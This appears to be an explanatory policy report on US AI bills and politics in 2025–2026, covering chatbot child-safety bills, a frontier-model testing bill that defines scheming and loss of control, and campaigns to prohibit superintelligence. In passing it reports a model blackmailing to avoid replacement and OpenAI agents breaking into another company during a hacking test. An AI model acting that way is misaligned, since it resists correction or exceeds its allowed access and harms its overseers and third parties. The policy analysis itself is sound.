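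The privacy objection is hard to avoid because a company cannot identify minors without also checking adults. The sponsors address it in the bill by limiting what data companies may collect and how long they may keep it. The revised version also lets an app store or phone operating system confirm a user's age, so the chatbot company may never need to see an identity document.

Garcia said that Character.AI had claimed First Amendment protection for its chatbots' messages, and that the court in her case had so far rejected the argument. Blumenthal told the hearing that a service sold for profit was not an exercise of free expression, but newspapers and films are also sold for profit. Prinstein argued more persuasively that Congress could regulate how chatbots work, including the features that make children believe they are human, without regulating what they discuss. This argument supports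 a rule against chatbots posing as licensed psychologists. It gives less support to a ban on companions, which would also stop a 17-year-old from writing a harmless adventure story with a fictional character.

The sponsors seem to have expected a court challenge. The bill declares that protecting children from AI companions is a "compelling governmental interest", which a law restricting protected speech usually has to serve. Courts also ask whether such a law is narrow enough, and the rewrite made the bill more likely to pass that test.

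The case for innovation includes children's access to useful tools as well as company profits. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology policy think tank, argued that age checks and blanket bans had already failed on social media and would cut children off from such tools. Ambrose preferred transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms, and warned that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork of rules.

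Doe's testimony is the best answer to the case for relying on parental controls. She had set them up and limited her son's screen time, but he still came to harm. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum". But their experiences do not show that a ban would work better, since a teenager who gets around parental controls may also get around an age check.

The AI LEAD Act faces a different complaint, that it is unfair to companies. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm, which National Law Review noted could raise due process concerns. A company cannot redesign a product it released years ago, so applying the bill to earlier harm would compensate victims without making past products safer. Durbin's general answer to the industry, quoted in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* from Senator Hawley's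 office, was to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly".

### Which Republicans signed on

By May 2026 the GUARD Act had 20 sponsors, 13 Democrats and seven Republicans. The Republicans were Hawley, Britt, Blackburn, Mike Lee of Utah, James Lankford of Oklahoma, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Only Hawley and Blackburn were also among the seven Republican senators who had opposed or questioned the moratorium before the 99 to 1 vote. Blackburn had left the deal with Cruz partly over children's safety. Child safety therefore attracted Republicans who had not publicly resisted the administration over state laws.

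The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school reported the vote as 22 to 0. The committee's 22 members at the time of the hearing included Cruz, the moratorium's Senate sponsor, and Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it. John Cornyn of Texas supported the bill as a measure against child abuse. In *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (2026), from his office, he praised Angela Paxton, the state senator who had asked him a year earlier to help remove the moratorium.

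Like the 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium, a unanimous vote in front of grieving parents is weak evidence of what senators believed. Sponsorship is better evidence because no senator has to sponsor a bill. By that measure, Republican support was much weaker for bills that weren't limited to protecting children. Hawley was the only Republican sponsor of the AI LEAD Act and the layoff bill when they were introduced. The comparison slightly favors the GUARD Act, which had had six months to gain sponsors.

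None of the three bills had become law by late 2026. Britt asked the leaders of both parties to bring the GUARD Act to the floor, but the Senate had not voted on it. In August, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill tracker, still listed the liability bill as only introduced. The layoff bill was still in committee in June, according to wtfvote.us' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*.

Republicans kept proposing milder rules for chatbots. John Curtis of Utah introduced a bill with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, in June 2026, and Jon Husted of Ohio introduced another in July with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. The Husted–Kim bill would require safeguards for parents and stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romance with children, as News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported.

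The House and Senate also disagreed about how strict the legislation should be. The House passed a package on children's online safety by a large majority in June. Several senators called it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own.

In November, Hawley and Durbin returned to the problem Doe had described with a bill to stop companies from forcing cases about children harmed online into arbitration. A proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included another of their bills, which would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Durbin, who retires in January 2027, urged Congress to pass the defence bill before the session ended.

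## The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced another bill with Richard Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938. The bill mentions superintelligence by name. It would require companies that build the largest AI models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A company that refused could not release its model. The department would then advise Congress on whether AI might escape human control and what the government could do if superintelligence seemed likely.

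The sponsors promoted the bill on other grounds in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), a press release from Hawley's office. Hawley talked about national security, civil liberties and labour protections, while Blumenthal talked about infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Neither man's statement mentioned superintelligence or loss of control, the most unusual parts of the bill.

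### What developers would have to do

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take just over three years to reach that number. The bill covers any company that designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, or takes steps to start training one. This would include a start-up that substantially modified someone else's model of that size.

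Covered developers would have to participate in the programme and give the energy secretary, on request, any material the programme needs. That could include the system's code, training data, design details and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). With the weights and the code, someone else can run the model. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both. Anyone who broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill sets no maximum and does not specify who would impose the fine.

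The department would have 90 days after enactment to set up the programme. Its staff would test how likely each AI system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", attack the system with methods at least as good as those real attackers use, and give the developer a formal report. Within 360 days the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification and licensing rules, and propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

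The bill sets no starting date for developers' duties, so they would apply as soon as it became law, even though the programme developers must join might not exist for up to 90 days. The programme would end after seven years, but the duty to participate in it would remain in law. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but Congress could remove the doubt by giving the duties and the programme the same start and end dates.

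Money is a bigger practical problem. The department would need testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers, but the bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) pointed out.

### Superintelligence, scheming and loss of control

The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, can match or exceed human performance in most domains, and may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly evade human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". The definition also covers an AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three criteria.

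The Act's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual meaning because a system that only matches people could qualify, but it is also narrower because it would exclude a system far more capable than any human if that system had no way of escaping control. Officials would therefore have to judge whether a system was controllable before deciding whether it was superintelligent.

The programme would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could seize a company. Nationalization would take a superintelligence away from the small class that Hawley, three weeks earlier, had warned national conservatives about, but a government laboratory could lose control of it as easily as a private one.

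Scheming means deceiving the people who design or operate a system, for example by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. Loss of control is much wider. The bill lists seven kinds, and any one is enough:

- behaving contrary to instructions or programming;
- deviating from rules that designers or operators have set;
- altering operating rules or safety limits without authorization;
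- operating beyond the intended scope;
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones;
- subverting oversight or shutdown;
- otherwise behaving unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity.

The blackmail test that Jack Clark described to the House committee in June would easily fit this list, since the model acted to avoid being replaced. But so would ordinary faults, because a chatbot that writes 120 words when asked for 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions. The seven items are alternatives and only the last mentions harm, which weakens any argument that the last item limits the whole list to behaviour that harms humanity.

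The definition only determines what the department measures, so no company would be fined because its chatbot was too wordy, but it could still make the measurements useless. Suppose a model ignores a trivial instruction once in 1,000 requests and tries to disable its own shutdown once in ten million. Together, these make 1,000.1 incidents per million requests. If the attempts to disable shutdown doubled, the total would rise only to 1,000.2, too small a change for a reader to notice. The department could avoid this by reporting each kind of incident separately, which the bill allows but does not require.

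Adverse incidents also include weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Putting jobs in the same definition as loss of control may help win votes, but the testers cannot assess both. They can find out in a laboratory whether a model tries to avoid being shut down, but not whether it will erode the labor market, because that depends on how employers use it.

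### Two cases under the bill

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold, and the department asks for the weights. The company puts the model on sale on 1 March without answering, and complies on 31 March. It owes at least $30 million for deploying the model in breach of the ban for 30 days. If a court treated the failure to answer the request as a separate violation, the minimum would be $60 million or more, depending on when the request was due. Publishing the weights for anyone to download would also count as deployment. In that case, complying on 31 March would stop the fines, but people could keep the copies they had already downloaded.

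The ban does not apply to a model that only the company's own staff use, because to "deploy" a system means to release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it outside the developer's custody. Staff could use the model for as long as they liked and for any purpose, including designing the next model. At the June hearing, Mark Beall had drawn his red line at a system that could build its own successors, which a company could cross without deploying anything.

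The duty to participate would still apply, because the company became a covered developer when it started training the model. If the secretary asked for the weights and the company refused for 30 days, it would again owe at least $30 million. But the company would not have to tell the department that the model existed, so officials would have to learn about it some other way before they could ask for the weights. The company might also argue that a model used only by its staff is not for use in interstate commerce. That would be hard to maintain if the model wrote software that the company sold across the country.

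The ban on deployment would not cover what an AI agent did after breaking out of its developer's computers by itself, because deployment is "an action taken by" the developer.

### How a compute threshold ages

The great advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that a company knows before training whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can be sure what a model can do until it exists. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes a less reliable one over time.

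If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in three years. That is a quarter of the bill's 10^26 threshold, so an equally dangerous model would fall outside the bill. Over the same period, cheaper chips would let more companies pass the threshold with models that were no longer among the most advanced, so the bill would also cover some harmless systems.

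The sponsors anticipated some of this by requiring the secretary's plan to account for improvements in efficiency and letting the secretary propose a new definition. But the new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which the president could veto. This stops the department from expanding its own authority, but it also leaves the number in the definition fixed whenever Congress is too busy or divided to act.

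### Disclosure or approval

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, described the bill as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". It quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling it "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI".

The bill does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The developer only has to participate in the testing program and hand over what the secretary asks for. The bill sets no passing score and gives the department no power to reject a model, so a company that cooperated fully could release a model immediately even if the tests showed that the model schemed constantly.

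Ball still has a point, because the bill never defines participation. If it means completing the tests, a company has to wait for the department to finish them, and the bill doesn't limit how long that can take or how often the secretary may ask for more material. An official who wanted to stop a release could keep asking. The company could sue, but the model might be obsolete by the time it won. Congress could remove most of this power to delay by setting a deadline after which a company that had cooperated could release its model.

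Coyle (2025), in *S 2938 Introduced*, reached a similar conclusion from the bill's text. He acknowledged that the bill gives the department no regulatory authority, but thought that requiring disclosure under threat of fines made it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow into active regulation. That is plausible because the plan for Congress must recommend licensing requirements, though Congress would have to vote for them.

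Coyle also objected that nothing in the bill would stop the department from sharing the companies' information, including under the Freedom of Information Act. That act already exempts trade secrets, so a member of the public probably couldn't get a model's weights through a request. Theft might be a greater risk, because the department could end up holding the weights of several competing companies in one place. The sponsors call for a "secure" programme but set no security rules for it.

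### Safety groups and the race with China

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on new technology, supported the bill. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, as saying that if Silicon Valley's innovators are right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs to get serious about oversight. This is a good argument to use on sceptics because they don't have to believe the predictions, only agree that companies making them should accept being tested.

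The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop superintelligence from being built prematurely, was more enthusiastic and more specific. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), which gives its author's own views, praised the bill for focusing on loss of control, weaponization and scheming, and took the mention of nationalization as a sign that the sponsors were serious. The paper somewhat overstated the disclosure rule, describing it as a duty to reveal essentially everything before deployment, when the bill requires a company to hand over only what the secretary requests.

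The analysis also found two gaps. The bill does not require disclosure before a company trains a model or uses it internally, although a superintelligence could threaten everyone before its developer released it. The bill also does not address developers abroad. The analysis called for the secretary's plan to cover how the United States could be sure that other countries were not building superintelligence, probably through agreements that each side could verify.

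Reason made the opposite complaint, that companies would spend time and resources "bubble-wrapping" their products instead of keeping America ahead in AI. It also viewed fears that AI would soon take people's jobs as overblown.

How much the bill would slow American companies depends mostly on the gap that worried MIRI: a developer could keep using a model internally, including for research on the next one, while the department tested it. If testing took a month, the company would lose a month of sales, but its research could continue. The lost sales would leave less money for the next model, but the company could keep most of its lead over Chinese developers. If Congress required tests before internal use, as MIRI would like, the bill would be safer, but Reason's objection would be much stronger.

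### Three senators

When Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill, its only cosponsor was Blumenthal, a Democrat, according to AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, joined on 19 March 2026, according to PRIA's bill tracker, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill still had two cosponsors in June, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

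Both Republicans had fought the moratorium on state AI laws. The other five Republicans who sponsored the GUARD Act had not signed on to this bill, but Blumenthal was the only Democrat who had, so Republican reluctance can't fully explain the lack of sponsors. Either few senators, Republican or Democratic, were drawn to testing for loss of control, or Hawley and Blumenthal did not try hard to recruit them.

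The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had sponsored the moratorium. Hawley and Blumenthal needed help on the committee, and Blackburn is a member. Chemical Facility Security News wrote that she might have enough influence, as a subcommittee chair, to get the bill considered, but that industry opposition might stop it. By June, none of the committee's 14 other Republicans had cosponsored the bill, and the committee had not acted on it.

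### The OpenAI inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their hacking ability. In September, Hawley opened an investigation through the Senate disaster management subcommittee he chairs. He sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October and asked for a wide range of documents (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*). Hawley called it "reckless" that the company had not acted more drastically once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue.

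Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report on the attack. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he criticised the company for giving outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, and that it was strengthening its security.

His letter to Altman went further than his statements when he introduced the bill. It said that experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI", and that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. But he presented this as other people's opinion, and elsewhere in the letter called such warnings "allegations". The question he asked in his own name was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?"

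S. 2938 would have helped him only partly. If Congress had passed it on the day he introduced it, the testing programme would have had to exist by the end of December 2025, seven months before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Its testers might have found out what the agents were capable of. But the bill could not have stopped OpenAI from running its own test, and it does not require companies to report incidents. It would have been most useful afterwards, when the secretary could have demanded the missing details and fined OpenAI for withholding them. Without such a law, senators had to ask OpenAI for information. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman the same week to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information to assess OpenAI's models.

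### The push for a vote

On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal had asked congressional leaders for a vote on the bill. The senators wrote that the recent attacks left no doubt that AI agents could damage computer systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a different AI bill with Amy Klobuchar. Cruz, who was also involved, said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of AI risk as a "hoax", but wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself before Congress turned some of its rules into law. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at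 their policy lunch that day.

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Altman declined to attend, and OpenAI said its invitation had arrived only the Friday before. Blumenthal urged support for S. 2938, but Hawley promoted another bill he planned to introduce. It would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) observed that Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party.

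Among the other Republicans on the subcommittee, Rick Scott of Florida, who had expressed concern about the moratorium in 2025, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life and said the United States had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but did not want the United States to fall behind China. Ashley Moody of Florida asked about fraud, children and the reporting of incidents. Scott's position suggests that a senator who worries about taking power from the states may see no reason to give Washington more power over AI companies.

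Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, which S. 2938 would not require. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups had made the same demand in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for independent evaluation before companies deploy models "both internally and externally". They also asked for binding safety standards set by the government. The Institute for Family Studies, where the conservative Michael Toscano works, also signed the letter. These groups now wanted considerably more than was in the bill Carson had welcomed a year before.

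Other negotiations also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that senators might not be able even to introduce a joint bill before the November election. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), one draft would have let the government block unsafe models, a power missing from S. 2938, but would also have overridden state AI laws.

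### Testing without a law

Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing "informally", which he thought was good. He wanted "a little more process around it" to make sure it continued.

Trump had set up that testing by executive order in June 2026. Companies can volunteer to give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking, for a review of up to 30 days before release. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a model (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). It still goes further than anything Vance offered in Paris in early 2025.

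Very little is known about how the tests work. The White House finished the framework for them by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using them. The framework covers models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It was still unpublished in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Later that autumn, officials declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement to settle the case, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

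Hawley's bill would make voluntary testing mandatory and fine companies that refused. The tests would cover scheming and loss of control as well as hacking, and the bill would require an annual report to Congress. The public would learn less than Blumenthal promised when he said the bill would give people the information they needed, because much of the testing would be classified and the secretary would not have to publish the plan.

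The voluntary system let officials start without waiting for Congress, and they can change the tests as models change, while S. 2938 would tie them to a fixed threshold. Companies may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. But a company can withdraw whenever the results might embarrass it, and the next president can cancel the order. Because the framework is secret, neither Congress nor the public can tell whether the tests are any good.

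The administration has continued to prefer voluntary commitments. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House to "layers of controls and audits", which Trump called "morally binding". Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments would not be enough. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that holds S. 2938, proposed a federal role in AI testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Like the kill-switch bill, S. 2938 will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

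## Steve Bannon's campaign and the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

Steve Bannon, who had helped defeat the moratorium in the summer of 2025, took his objections to AI companies to the audience of his programme, *War Room*, while Hawley put his into bills. That October, Bannon signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, which went further than any of Hawley's bills. Within a year he appeared at the same AI conference as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont.

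### The case on *War Room*

Bannon built his argument on the predictions of AI executives. In remarks that Salon quoted in June 2025, he called Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman "horsemen of the apocalypse" and said they were describing a "Big Bang" for artificial intelligence. He believed them and expected the most radical change in human history. He said "the most irresponsible people" were bringing it about for money, power and eternal life, and that "it must be stopped."

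Joe Allen, a *War Room* correspondent, told Salon that he did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally. Allen also said conservatives differ over the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and progress runs out of control. He thought the broadcaster Alex Jones took the idea "entirely too seriously", while some mainstream conservatives knew or cared nothing about the technology. Between them he saw many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims who felt "enormous apprehension".

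Bannon relied on executives' predictions, so he did not have to make a technical argument, but his case was only as strong as those predictions. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Salon that many of the industry's warnings were in effect marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps companies raise money. If so, Bannon was repeating claims that helped the companies he opposed. But Acemoglu did not dismiss the technology, and although he had once expected AGI within 60 years, he now thought it might come sooner.

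In a November episode, Bannon warned listeners that companies wanted their productivity only until the robots were ready and would then "toss you aside like trash", Fortune (2025) reported. In another, he called the AI industry's leaders "boy geniuses" who were incompetent outside "a very narrow area of tech", according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*. Raw Story's *'Dangerous': Steve Bannon leads MAGA civil war on Trump's AI policy* reported his complaint that a nail salon on Capitol Hill faced more restrictions than "the most dangerous technologies in the history of mankind".

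Bannon told Axios in December that catering to large technology companies was a political trap for Trump, because the president's most committed supporters detested them. He predicted that the executives would be "the first to jump ship" when the midterm campaign turned ugly. According to The Verge, Allen said on *War Room* that month that if Trump signed an order against state AI laws, he would "incur the outrage" of people who had trusted him to defend them. Allen thought technology companies were probably a greater threat to those people's jobs and rights than immigrants were.

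The White House replied that AI would make workers more productive and that building data centres and power plants would create jobs. Axios pointed out that the benefits might arrive only after a few years of pain, so Republicans could lose votes even if the administration was right about the economics.

Bannon told Mitchell that fear of losing jobs to AI was a major reason for Trump's decline among Generation Z. Trump's approval in that group had fallen by 42 points in a year, which is some evidence for Bannon's warning but does not show that fear of AI caused the fall.

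### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

Bannon used the word "control" for two different problems. One was who would hold power. In an interview shortly after a conservative conference in December 2025, he asked, "Who controls the country?" and wanted to know whether "tech bros" or the American people would decide its direction. This complaint assumes that somebody will control AI and objects to who that will be.

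Bannon also told the interviewer, Jon Stokes, that people were "summoning the demon" and that "You can't unwind this." Stokes, who co-founded a company that makes AI writing tools, took the demon to be an alien superintelligence, the same threat that atheist safety researchers describe. Stokes's article for Blaze Media, *Silicon Rebellion*, is the best evidence that Bannon fears loss of control. But "You can't unwind this" could also mean that the owners of AI would become too powerful to remove.

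Bannon's complaint about power and the fear of losing control of a superintelligence need different remedies. If the government took over the leading AI companies and put elected officials in charge, Bannon might approve, since he had already urged Trump to nationalise Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, according to Salon. But officials could lose control of a superintelligence too. If researchers instead found a reliable way to make a superintelligence obey its owners, the fear of losing control would go away, but Bannon's complaint would become much more serious, because a few executives would have an obedient system more capable than any person.

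Most of Bannon's quoted remarks from 2025 concern the owners of AI companies. When he said on 6 November that "These people are out of control", he was talking about executives, not machines. He appears to worry about both, but he explained his concern about the owners' power in much more detail.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute said it still wanted controllable AI tools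 for specific problems in fields such as health and energy.

Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck were the best-known conservatives to sign the call. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore may have been a more surprising signatory, because he was among Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted. Mark Beall, who had told a House committee in June that humanity was racing against time, also signed.

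They joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the most prominent AI researchers, and five Nobel laureates. Susan Rice, President Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Obama. Acemoglu signed four months after describing much of the industry's talk as marketing. The two positions are compatible because a company can exaggerate how close it is to building something dangerous while still trying to build it.

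The institute publicised no signatures from sitting Republican members of Congress. In its newsletter, it reported almost 65,000 signatures and mentioned seven former members of Congress, but named no current member from either party (Future of Life Institute). A sitting Republican's signature would have been excellent publicity, so the institute probably had none to announce at that point.

In a national poll the institute also released, 30 per cent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent wanted to wait for confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. Five per cent supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not support that, because the other 95 per cent could include people who want American companies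 to race under some rules and people with no opinion.

### What a signature commits a person to

Signing the statement creates no legal duty. The text does not specify who would enforce the prohibition, which countries it would cover, or how anyone would measure scientific consensus. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Hawley's testing bill, objected that the statement lacked a mechanism, while the writer Scott Alexander defended it, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Ball's criticism would be decisive against a bill but matters less for a statement of aims, because people often agree on a goal before they agree on how to reach it.

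The signatories disagreed about how strong the demand was. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence was by definition something people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could never agree that it was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent.

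The two conditions also match the two meanings of control. Scientific consensus would address the fear that nobody can control a superintelligence, and public consent would address the complaint that a few executives are deciding for everyone. Someone who cared about only one could therefore sign.

Signatories accept that the prohibition should stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for it. This could be awkward for a populist, because if most Americans wanted superintelligence while scientists still doubted its safety, the prohibition would continue against the majority's wishes. Bannon's signature is good evidence that he wants superintelligence stopped for now, but weak evidence of his reason.

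### Building an alliance

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt to AI training, but Silicon Valley ignored the request, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The institute followed its October 2025 statement with a private meeting of political and civic leaders from the left and right in New Orleans in January 2026. Tegmark invited the participants, according to The Verge. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union leader whom Ted Cruz had named on the Senate floor as an enemy of the moratorium, could not attend but helped draft the resulting declaration.

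Bannon, Beck, the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions) and the Progressive Democrats of America signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published in March. Besides superintelligence, it covers issues such as accountability for AI companies and protection for children. In the institute's polling, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI (Future of Life Institute (2026)). Few accelerationists would object to that principle, so the result is weak evidence of support for a prohibition. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states.

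Allen helped start another group, Humans First. He met the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025 and began discussing the project with them that summer. Two people who worked at the centre incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The centre also lent the group start-up money, which it was to repay from donations. Humans First began as a nonpartisan organisation with left and right coalitions, but later called itself conservative. Amy Kremer, who had co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right-wing coalition and became the group's chairwoman.

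The largest sums went to a separate organisation, Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The group announced a $15 million campaign for Republicans that featured Hawley, Tom Cotton, Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds of Florida (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI companies and investors, spent over $22 million on the primaries, compared with more than $13 million from Public First (Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*).

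### The letter of May 2026

In May 2026 Humans First sent Trump a letter from Bannon, Kremer, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and dozens of other Trump allies. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level." It asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them, and compared such models to nuclear materials and aircraft, which governments already control or certify.

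About three dozen of the 61 signatories were church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Michael Toscano, Geoffrey Miller and Jason Van Beek, who works for the Future of Life Institute.

The letter's proposal is weaker than the October statement's, because a company could release any model that passed. It is stronger than Hawley's testing bill, which gives officials no power to reject a model. The letter also describes the danger differently, emphasising threats such as help with designing bioweapons, breaking into infrastructure and manipulating financial markets, which are mostly things that people might do with AI. A signatory could support government approval for those reasons without thinking that an AI system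 would ever escape human control.

The signatories had reason to think Republican voters agreed with them. A poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, Fortune (2026) reported. The institute campaigns for such tests, but an earlier survey by the Pew Research Center, which has no stake in the issue, found that 56 per cent of Republicans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough, according to Salon.

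Trump did not give them what they asked for. Within days of the letter he backed away from a planned order on AI, and the version he signed on 2 June made the reviews voluntary. The letter probably did little to bring about those reviews. According to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), the White House was already considering stronger oversight, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give officials early access to their models before the letter appeared. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed the June order but said that the government should be able to block a dangerous release.

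### Bannon and Sanders at one conference

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" at a Washington hotel. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) reported that Bannon, Sanders and the actor Ashley Judd took part. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, drew loud applause when he proposed to "ban AI systems that are too powerful for humans to control". He and Sanders were about to introduce a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders told AI executives to stop giving hundreds of millions of dollars to political committees.

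Bannon and Sanders agree about the power of rich technology executives, and Sanders's speech repeated what he had long said about oligarchy. The bill went further and proposed banning superintelligence itself. Janssen thought the event showed a real desire to confront the industry, but could not see how it would lead to action. The House members who opened the event disagreed about how to regulate AI. Bannon could bring an audience to the alliance, but he had no vote in Congress, where Republican leaders opposed far milder measures.

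### Would a prohibition help China?

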